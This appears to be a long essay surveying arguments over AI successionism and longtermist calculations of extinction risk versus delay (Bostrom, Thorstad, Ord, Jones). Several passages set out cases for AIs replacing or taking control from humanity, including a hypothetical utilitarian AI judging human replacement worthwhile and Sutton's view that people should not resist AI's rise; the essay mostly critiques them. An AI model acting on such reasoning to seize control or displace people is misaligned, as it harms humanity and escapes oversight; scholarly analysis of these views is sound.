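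The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to this line of thought in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*. He doesn't see why consciousness should require a system to make and maintain itself, but if it does, he thinks engineers could build AI that meets the requirement, and he describes a minimal example. His reply works against treating self-maintenance as a simple test for consciousness, but less well against Seth's broader view, since a program that repairs itself still doesn't do most of what living bodies do. Talking to an AI can't settle whether it is conscious either, because an AI trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

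How much this uncertainty matters depends on how good the successors' lives might be. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they would be conscious. If a conscious successor's life were twice as good as a human life, the expected value of each successor would be 0.8 human lives, so replacing humans would reduce expected value. If it were ten times as good, the expected value would be 4 human lives, and a person who maximised expected value would accept a 60% chance of a future with no experience in it. But nobody has to make that choice now. A mistaken replacement would leave nobody to notice the error, whereas waiting would allow time for research that might reveal more about consciousness.

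Shiller grants that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that artificial minds are conscious. He warns opponents not to rely on this doubt alone, since better science might remove it and they would then need a moral objection.

Consciousness would give AIs moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake, but it would not by itself make them humanity's successors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that people should not resist their rise. If AIs have interests, the charge of slavery is serious. But the usual remedy for slavery is freedom and equal rights, which does not require the former owners to give up their own place in the world.

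The economist Robin Hanson gives a different reason to favour AIs in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. In general evolutionary theory, he says, a descendant is any later thing that inherits features and passes them on, and AIs are inheriting nearly everything about human culture that they can. Novels and computer viruses also count as their authors' descendants by this definition, so Hanson ranks descendants by how much they inherit, how much support they need, how little they harm others and how widely they are likely to spread. Some of these criteria are odd moral standards, since a harmful ideology, for example, can spread widely. Hanson's argument also faces a difficulty if Sutton is right that future AI will learn mainly from experience instead of human data, because such AI might inherit less human culture, though it might also have fewer human vices.

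### Whether their values would be good

Vox describes successionists as people who think AIs could become our moral superiors and therefore object even to aligning them with human values. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, examines the idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). If moral claims can be true or false, a more intelligent being might discover more of the true ones, as it might in mathematics. Hendrycks thinks the case for objective moral truth is too uncertain to stake humanity's future on. Even if objective moral truths exist, nobody knows what the AIs would discover. A powerful utilitarian AI might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them would produce more pleasure.

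A committed successionist could welcome that conclusion and say that if the AI were right, we should want it to win. But this requires the AI to act on what it discovers. People often know what is right and do something else, and Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Shiller avoids the problem by assuming that designers can choose their creations' character, which amounts to assuming that they have solved much of the alignment problem.

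Sutton's route to succession makes good values less likely. He opposes central control of AI and expects the most intelligent beings to gain power. Hendrycks argues that this kind of competition favours AIs that pursue their own interests and gain influence at others' expense. The winning AI might have neither of the traits Faggella wants, so anyone who cares about a worthy successor has a reason to reject Sutton's advice not to interfere.

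Comparing humans and AIs by their total welfare also creates a problem. *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for a future shared by humans and AI, imagines data centres running a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely happy. If each human life is worth 100 units of welfare and each AI life only 0.01, the AIs have a trillion units in total, while eight billion people have 800 billion. Someone who cared only about the total would have to prefer the AIs, even though each AI's life would be one ten-thousandth as good as a human's.

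*Eigenism* avoids this result by giving moral weight only to wellbeing that is connected to existing lives, so a large number of interchangeable AIs would add little. This restriction is hard to accept, because a stranger with no ties to anyone surely matters as much as someone with many friends. A simpler response is to refuse to rank futures by total happiness alone. Shiller can accept this, since he bases his argument on artificial lives being much better than human ones and takes no position on whether larger populations are better.

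### Changing, dying out and being killed

Humans could disappear in very different ways, and people who favour one may be horrified by another.

| Route | What happens to people alive at the time | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | They, or later generations, alter themselves until their descendants are no longer human | Moravec describes it, and Kurzweil hopes for it |
| Voluntary dying out | They live out their lives and have few or no biological children | Shiller defends it |
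| Killing | They die early and against their will | Shiller rules out force, and Sutton wants change to be voluntary |

The philosopher Émile Torres separates *going* extinct, the process by which people disappear, from *being* extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, only the process can be bad, so nothing bad would happen if everybody freely chose to have no children. On a further-loss view, the state is also bad, because it lacks things such as art, friendship or the happiness of future people. Pro-extinctionists think the state would be better than humanity's survival, although most of them would still condemn killing people to reach it.

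Succession complicates the further-loss view because AI successors would remain after humans were gone. Someone who regrets only the lost happiness might find nothing to regret if the successors were conscious and flourishing, but someone who values human music or human families would still see a loss. Bostrom defines existential catastrophe in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes AI, so a successful replacement of humanity would not necessarily count as one. Two people who both want to prevent "human extinction" may therefore want to prevent different outcomes.

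Voluntary extinction would be slow and easy to reverse. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would fall below 8,000 after 20 generations, or roughly 600 years. But if just 1% of people disagreed, and they and their descendants had three children per woman, the population could return to eight billion within about 350 years. Shiller's refusal to coerce anyone makes his proposal much less frightening, but also much less likely to succeed, because without force almost everyone would have to agree for centuries.

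Torres doubts that gradual change is a gentler alternative. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), they argue that the term "successionism" draws attention to people who would let separate AIs displace humanity, and away from the many who want to become posthuman themselves. Torres also finds it implausible that ordinary humans would live on beside posthumans, which they call the coexistence view, because humans would be useless to the new rulers and would use up resources those rulers wanted. This is a serious worry about a world in which humans have no power, but the prediction is too certain because it assumes that posthumans would keep nothing that was not useful. People have destroyed many whales and old churches, but they also protect others that are not useful to them.

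Extinction with no successor is a different goal. Benatar, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because of an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Someone who never exists therefore avoids all the pain and misses nothing, so Benatar thinks people should stop having children and let humanity end. He opposes killing, since people who already exist have an interest in living. His argument also counts against successionism, including Shiller's goal of filling the world with good lives, because a conscious AI that could suffer would be harmed by its creation just as a child would. Critics reply that a lifetime of joy with one pinprick would then be worse than no life, which few people can believe.

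### What Page, Musk, Thiel and others have said

The most famous story concerns Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Elon Musk says that when he worried about AI wiping out humanity, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours their own species. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that he heard the two argue at a party in California's Napa Valley, where Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, and the New York Times dated it to 2015. Tegmark's account makes it likely that they had such an argument, but none of these accounts comes from Page. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, also by Torres, counts Page among those who want a new species to replace ours. The party story does not establish that, since someone can object to favouring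 humans without hoping that they disappear.

Musk's position is now less clear. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reproduces a post from 5 October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post suggests that Musk could regard such a future as a success, but he did not say that humans should die out, and one sentence on social media is weak evidence of a settled view.

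Altman used the same image in a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. He wrote that humans could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a successful way to merge with it. He preferred the merger, and his examples of it ranged from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. Torres, who wrote the Truthdig article, interprets the merger as everyone becoming a digital mind, and therefore as human extinction. Altman has said he would love to upload his brain, which supports part of that reading, but merging through friendship with a chatbot would leave people human.

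In June 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. When Douthat asked again, Thiel said yes, then talked about transforming human bodies and minds. The introduction to an interview with Torres in Jacobin (2025) names Thiel and Musk among adherents of a worldview in which digital posthumans replace people. Evotek's *Beyond Humanity*, though also critical, says that Thiel's version involves extending biological bodies, which fits his answer better.

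It is hard to tell from such stories how many people who build AI hold successionist views. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but these estimates don't show whether the researchers would object to that outcome. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts arguments about AI risk and counts four speakers who argued that AI could carry life from Earth into space. It counts five who argued that superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, which is not an argument for replacing humanity. The counts show which arguments people use, but they don't measure how common successionist views are among AI developers.

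Some people in the industry seem more resigned than enthusiastic. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory told her he expected an AI to rule people permanently. He said this was not the outcome he preferred, but he hoped the AI would be benevolent. His greatest fear was that everybody might die. Michael Parekh (2026) discusses a new word, "handoverism", for the idea that humanity will or should choose to give AI control. A handover differs from replacement because everyone could survive it, but people who had given up control could do little to prevent replacement later.

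### Consent and attachment

Teslo objects that even hopeful visions of life after AGI leave little room for people to govern themselves. If a few developers create a successor, billions of people lose their say in what happens next. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or governments anyway, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. His first point is true, but it is a reason to give people more influence. His second also applies to successionists, since anyone who builds a superintelligence to inherit the world is imposing a future on everyone else. Shiller's version of succession avoids most of Teslo's objection because it lets each person decide whether to have children, though it still matters who gets to create the artificial minds that compete with those children for resources.

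Other critics appeal to an attachment to humanity. The writer Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that people who care about the distant future should care as much about keeping humanity human as about preventing extinction. A visitor to Pompeii can still recognise the lives of people who died two thousand years ago, and Hoel wants that continuity to last. He admits that what counts as human is "awfully subjective", which makes it hard to say how much change would end that continuity.

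Shiller replies that attachment to our own species resembles bias in favour of our own sex or race. Bernard Williams had already rejected this comparison in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined benevolent and far wiser aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought people could reasonably resist, and that a human who sided with the aliens would be making a strange mistake about loyalty. Racists harm others by denying that they matter, whereas someone who wants humanity to continue can grant that AIs matter and still decline to give up everything for them, as parents can favour their children without thinking that other children count for less.

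Attachment also affects whether replacement would involve only a small sacrifice for people, as Shiller's principle requires. Scheffler argues that people would lose much of their reason to do research, write or build institutions if they knew humanity would soon die out. Shiller expects the last humans to have the company of their artificial offspring, who might continue some of this work. That would comfort people who thought of AIs as their children. For everybody else the loss could be severe, and Shiller's argument would not meet its own requirement until many more people shared his view of AI.

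Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suspects that many people may come to accept successionism for bad reasons. Working on AI while believing it might kill everyone is painful, and an ideology that presents humanity's replacement as progress would relieve that pain. He expects such ideologies to spread for that reason, helped by ideas that stress how cruel or limited humans are. Developers who find successionism comforting therefore have good reason to be suspicious of it. Kulveit's explanation does not show that successionism is false, and its supporters can explain their opponents' views in a similar way, since evolution would have given people a strong attachment to their own kind whether or not it was justified.

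Some defenders of successionism have moved towards a milder position. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines using advanced technology to create a forest with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, and says it would be wonderful but no reason to replace all the existing forests. In the same way, new kinds of minds could be worth creating without being worth the end of humanity. Hoel and Williams could accept that, and so could Shiller if he took his own suggestion of small human communities seriously. But the commenter no longer claims that new minds should replace humanity, which is what made successionism controversial.

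## Extinction against delay when all future people count

On an impersonal view, extinction is bad mainly because it prevents all later people from existing. Delay causes the same kind of loss. If humanity could one day settle other solar systems and fill them with people, each year it puts this off is a year in which those people do not exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the size of this loss and argued that the risk of extinction matters far more than delay.

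### What a second of delay costs

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. Bostrom's estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it contains about 10^13 stars. A civilisation could get about 10^42 operations a second from each star, using computers that engineers had already outlined. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations a second or fewer, so each star could power about 10^25 human minds at once. Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans, assuming ten billion around an average star, for readers who doubt that computers could have minds.

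| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| People per star at any time | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| People in the supercluster at any time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10^29 | More than 10^13 |

The last row follows if each person lives for a century, or about three billion seconds. Even at the lower figure, each second of delay loses over a thousand times as many lives as there are people on Earth today.

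Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living, and that value adds up across people and does not shrink with time. He does not assume that only happiness matters. Someone who cares about friendship, knowledge or beauty would reach the same conclusion, as long as twice as much of these things is about twice as good.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, because a delay loses only the first part of a very long future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He holds this view even though these numbers seem to support developing technology as fast as possible. He says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

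He doesn't spell out the algebra, but it is short. Suppose a settled universe would produce value *v* every year until a fixed end date *T* years away. If people wait *d* years to become safer, they survive to settle it with probability *p*, so the expected value is *pv*(*T* − *d*). If they hurry, the probability is *p* − 0.01, and the expected value is (*p* − 0.01)*vT*. The two are equal when *d* = 0.01*T*/*p*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so let *T* be one billion. Since *p* cannot be more than 1, the break-even delay is at least ten million years, and if *p* is only 50%, it is 20 million.

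By the same reasoning, if survival is otherwise likely, a fifty-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by about one in 20 million. But a pause would also prolong exposure to wars, pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI could have prevented. If these add up to a 0.01% risk of extinction each year, fifty more years would lower the chance of survival by about half a percentage point, which matters 100,000 times as much as the lost time. Anyone who uses Bostrom's method to judge a pause therefore has to compare the total risk with and without the pause, and can practically ignore the delay itself.

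For utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, Bostrom reduces all this to one rule: "Minimize existential risk!" Elsewhere he calls it maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule does not favour stopping technology permanently, because he also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

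A reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for what extinction would destroy, although Bostrom used it for the value lost through delay.

Bostrom noted in the same paper that the rule does not carry over to a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each living person. He considered that a very large disaster, but comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one priority among several. If some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit, they have an enormous amount to gain, and speed matters because the technology must arrive before they die. He thought it unwarranted to put the chance of such survival below about 1%. People who hold a person-affecting view therefore have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk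 of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom returned to this calculation in detail in 2026.

### Tiny probabilities and distant people

When so many lives are at stake, very small changes in risk can seem to outweigh everything else. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Philosophers worry that this reasoning is fanatical, because someone who always maximises expected value will give up any certain benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of a large enough one.

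The blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts this kind of reasoning in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, the expected number is still 10^48. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then be worth 10^28 lives. The arithmetic is correct, but the same reasoning implies that you should hand your wallet to a stranger who promises to save 10^60 lives with it, as long as you think there is even the slightest chance he is telling the truth.

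The case for preventing extinction does not depend on tiny probabilities. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. The chance that one person's donation prevents extinction may well be minute, but the chance that a government or a treaty does so could be much larger. If Hinton is right that superintelligence carries at least a 10% risk of wiping out humanity, and better preparation could halve that risk, the reduction would be at least five percentage points, which is large enough to take seriously under ordinary theories of probability.

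Other critics doubt that future people count fully. On a person-affecting view, most of the loss Bostrom describes disappears.

A milder view is that future people count, but for less, and this makes little difference. Suppose ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and a year of a future person's life counts one-hundredth as much as a year of ours. The future would still outweigh 40 years of life for everyone now alive by about 300,000 to one. The comparison between extinction and delay would hardly change either, because both losses fall mainly on future people and a lower weight would shrink them in the same proportion.

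Discounting by date has a much greater effect, because it gives the distant future almost no weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of about four months if survival is otherwise almost certain. At 0.1% a year, it is worth about ten years. Bostrom said his conclusion could still hold with some discounting, but these figures suggest that the rate would have to be extremely low or fall over time.

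In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against any pure time preference. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and those who receive it later are usually richer, but these reasons do not apply to wellbeing itself. Ord also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others received a benefit.

Another objection is that Bostrom assumes future lives would be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers what follows if we know little or nothing about whether the long-term future will be good or bad overall. If this ignorance is strong enough, some global health charities are more cost-effective than work to prevent extinction. Assuming complete ignorance seems too pessimistic, since people generally try to make their own lives better. But even moderate doubt strengthens the case for working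 to improve the futures in which humanity survives, in addition to making survival more likely.

### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's ten-million-year figure also rests on the assumption that humanity will be safe for a billion years once it has escaped the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) asks what happens if that assumption is false. He disputes the numbers but accepts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument, including the claim that future people count fully.

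In his simplest model, each century of human life has value *v* and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Let *V* be the expected value of the whole future. Humanity gets the value of this century and any later ones only if it survives this century, so *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*). Solving this gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is therefore worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

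Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Even eliminating it would be worth only one century, because the risk returns in the next. If the risk is 20%, one percentage point of extra survival is worth five years.

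High risk makes a catastrophe more likely, but if the risk continues, it also leaves less of a future to save. This is awkward for people who argue both that humanity is in great danger and that preventing extinction has astronomical value. The problem remains even if later centuries are better. Suppose the second century is worth four times as much as the first, the third nine times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth nearly 50,000 times as much as this century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20%. If the value of each century doesn't grow, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths as much as this century.

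Preventing extinction can still have enormous value if we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when risk is high but will become very low if humanity survives this period. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk on this assumption. The figures below are in centuries of human life and are based on a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes.

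| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing extinction risk has large value only if the dangerous period is short and is followed by nearly complete safety. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces this danger for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to put a lot of effort into surviving. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

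Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united and more patient. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as each of those countries does now. He thinks a twentyfold increase in concern would help, but would reduce risk far less than the argument requires. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by helping a single authority manage the remaining risks. This omission matters here because many people who want aligned superintelligence hope it will protect humanity in a similar way.

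Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion reply that their case does not require a time of perils to be likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then drop to one in a million per century. By Thorstad's own formula, a 10% cut in this century's risk would in that case be worth about 16,000 centuries. The cut's expected value is therefore at least 1,600 centuries, even if it is worth almost nothing otherwise. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* also accepts that Thorstad's argument might make preventing extinction about 100 times less valuable, but argues that the remaining value is vast.

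Thorstad would answer that one in a million per century is an extraordinary level of safety. In another paper from 2023, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he points out that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century, around 100,000 times lower than 20%. So the dispute is largely about how likely such safety is. Thorstad is right that Bostrom's figure depends on it, but he would need very strong reasons to justify a probability so low that the long future stopped mattering.

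The same paper shows how these assumptions affect a practical decision. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Their most favourable estimate was about 13 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad includes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, it rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, so the programme could still be good value, though not astronomically better than everything else.

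### Moving progress forward by a year

Bostrom treats faster progress as valuable but less important than safety. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks whether it is valuable at all. He imagines a graph of humanity's quality of life over time, where the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If people could advance science, wealth, institutions and morals together by one year, the rest of the curve would move a year to the left.

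Whether this is an improvement depends on how the curve ends. Suppose humanity has only five years left, and its yearly value rises from 1 to 5 over that time. A sixth year would be worth 6.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress as normal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year earlier | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | None | 14 |

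If the end date is fixed, people skip a year at the present level and get an extra year at the final level, so they lose 1 and gain 6. If the end also comes a year earlier, they still skip the present year but don't get the extra year. Each of the first four years is better than it would have been, but the total is lower. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

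Ord gives a general formula in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. If the present level is *v*₀, the final level is *v*τ and progress is brought forward by a short time δ*t*, total value changes by about (*v*τ − *v*₀)δ*t* when the end date is fixed. If the end also comes earlier by δ*t*, the change is about −*v*₀δ*t*. The same reasoning applies to a permanent increase in the speed of progress. A civilisation that went through every stage twice as fast, including the last, would spend half as long at each level and achieve half the total value.

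The end date would be fixed if humanity lasted until the Sun burned out or a large asteroid struck. It would move if progress led to a fatal war, used up resources or produced a technology that soon killed everyone. Nobody knows which kind of ending is more likely, so let *q* be the probability that the date is fixed. People lose a year at the present level in either case and gain a year at the final level with probability *q*, so faster progress is good on average if *q* is greater than *v*₀/*v*τ. Ord points out that if life in the final years will be ten times as good as it is now, a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough to break even. He considers this a promising way to defend progress. The defence depends on the last years being very good, which might not be true of a civilisation in decline.

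Bostrom's estimates of the loss from delay assume that the future ends at a fixed time, because when stars burn out does not depend on how fast people develop technology. The loss does not grow with the length of the future. If humanity reaches a high level and stays there for a million years, getting there one year earlier is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival would be far easier to achieve, since moving everything forward by a year might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

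### Why faster progress might still be good

People who favour faster progress often point out that science and economic growth have historically made lives longer and more prosperous. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* describes this as evidence that further progress will be good too, while accepting that Ord's argument is powerful. But we cannot tell from rising living standards whether progress has also been bringing humanity's end nearer. In the table above, faster progress makes four of the five years better even when it makes the total worse.

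Economic models can hide the problem in two ways. If a model assumes that progress continues forever, there is always a better year to bring forward, and the point where the lost year counts never comes. If it discounts the future heavily, losses at the end count for very little. Ord does not think heavy discounting offers much of an endorsement of progress, because progress would then be good only if we care little about the people who live last.

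A stronger defence is that progress might lengthen humanity's future. This depends on Bostrom's old distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous condition, like the risk of staying in a house with faulty wiring. A transition risk comes from making a change, like the risk of surgery, and making the change sooner does not reduce it. If humanity faces a state risk of 0.1% a year until it develops a protective technology, developing it a year earlier raises the chance of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point. By Bostrom's reckoning, if humanity's future would last a billion years, that increase is worth around a million years of delay.

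Ord accepts that progress could help in this way, but he thinks natural dangers are too small for it to help much. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and he puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 1,000 per century. Most of the danger now seems to come from human inventions, which faster progress may make available sooner. An answer in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cites economic models in which growth also lowers later risk. If those models are right, Ord's objection is much weaker, but the case for progress then depends on reducing risk, not just on reaching a richer world sooner.

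Ord's argument also leaves open whether progress is better than stasis. If the world stopped improving at the first level in the table, its total would be 5, compared with 14 if it progressed a year ahead of schedule and ended early.

### An urn that may contain a black ball

Ord doesn't try to say which kind of ending is more likely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom had given a reason to expect progress to bring disaster nearer. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

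Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Banning nuclear physics would only have made students wonder why, and governments could not have confiscated every piece of glass. Before long, anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

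The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

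Easy nuclear weapons are one kind of black ball. Another might give powerful states a strong incentive to attack first. A third might tempt millions of people to do something slightly harmful that adds up to a disaster, as burning fossil fuels would if the climate were several times more sensitive. A fourth might have a hidden danger. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. In 1945, scientists had relied on calculations to show that the first nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation.

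If each invention has the same small chance of being a black ball, inventing faster brings disaster closer. If that chance is one in 1,000, humanity can expect to last about 100 years with ten major inventions a year, but only about 50 with twenty. At the faster pace, people would on average have the same number of inventions before the end but half as long to enjoy them. This matches Ord's case in which faster progress brings the end forward.

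But the hypothesis does not by itself show that human extinction will come sooner. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting global output by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from an event of that size. He also mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe, and that version would matter most to Ord's argument. Bostrom considers even the weaker version an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

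The urn is also misleading because the danger of an invention depends on what else people have invented. A new virus is less dangerous to a society that can make a vaccine in weeks. Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, so a society that slows down becomes less able to deal with dangers it has not foreseen. If technological maturity is stable, as the critique *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes, stopping before reaching it leaves people exposed to whatever they have already invented. But continuing helps only if protection arrives in time, and a defence may cost more or take longer to build than the weapon.

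The hypothesis is also hard to test, because the next invention might be ruinous however many harmless ones came before it. A long run without disaster suggests that ruinous inventions are rare, but it is weaker evidence about new fields such as synthetic biology, where people will be able to do things that no earlier generation could.

Many people will object most strongly to the remedies. Bostrom argues that general protection against black balls would require much more effective policing and global government, and for some inventions, real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. A government with those powers could prevent some catastrophes, but it could also become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Bostrom says the hypothesis does not settle whether such powers would be desirable overall. Someone who follows Bostrom's rule of minimising existential risk would have to count the risk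 of permanent tyranny as well as that of the black ball.

He sees little hope in giving up technological development altogether, which would amount to permanent stagnation. He recommends differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make nuclear weapons easier to build, and support better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Ord is open to the same approach but warns that it may be uncomfortable for supporters of progress in general, because if advancing everything would be harmful and advancing some things would be good, then advancing only the rest must be worse than advancing everything.

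Slowing only the dangerous inventions requires people to recognise them in advance. Bostrom admits that his original urn metaphor does not allow this, because the colour of each ball is a surprise. Even with good foresight, the approach may only delay the danger. If some weapon remains easier to build than any defence against it, even at technological maturity, changing the order of inventions will not make the world safe.

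## Economic models of growth, longer lives and extinction risk

Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed depends on people who might live millions of years from now. Economists have asked the narrower question of how much danger people would accept to become richer or live longer. They have some evidence from how people weigh money against small risks of death when choosing a job or a car. American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules.

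In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by *g*, say 10%, and carries a chance *δ*, say 1%, that the AI kills everyone. After *T* years, consumption has risen by a factor of e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*δT*). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

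To compare the extra growth with the extra risk, Jones works out what a year of life is worth in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The planner should keep the AI running while this ratio is below *g*/*δ*. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, so the planner switches the AI on and turns it off once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With a 2% risk, *g*/*δ* is 5, so the planner never starts. Jones admits that both risks are "completely made up".

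### Why riches can have a ceiling

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly money loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula for utility, meaning the value of a year lived at consumption *c*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*), or *ū* + ln *c* when *γ* = 1

Here *c* = 1 is today's average American consumption, death has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes life better than death. The coefficient *γ* measures risk aversion. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if *γ* is 1 and by three-quarters if *γ* is 2. Economists call these preferences constant relative risk aversion, because people are equally reluctant to gamble a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor.

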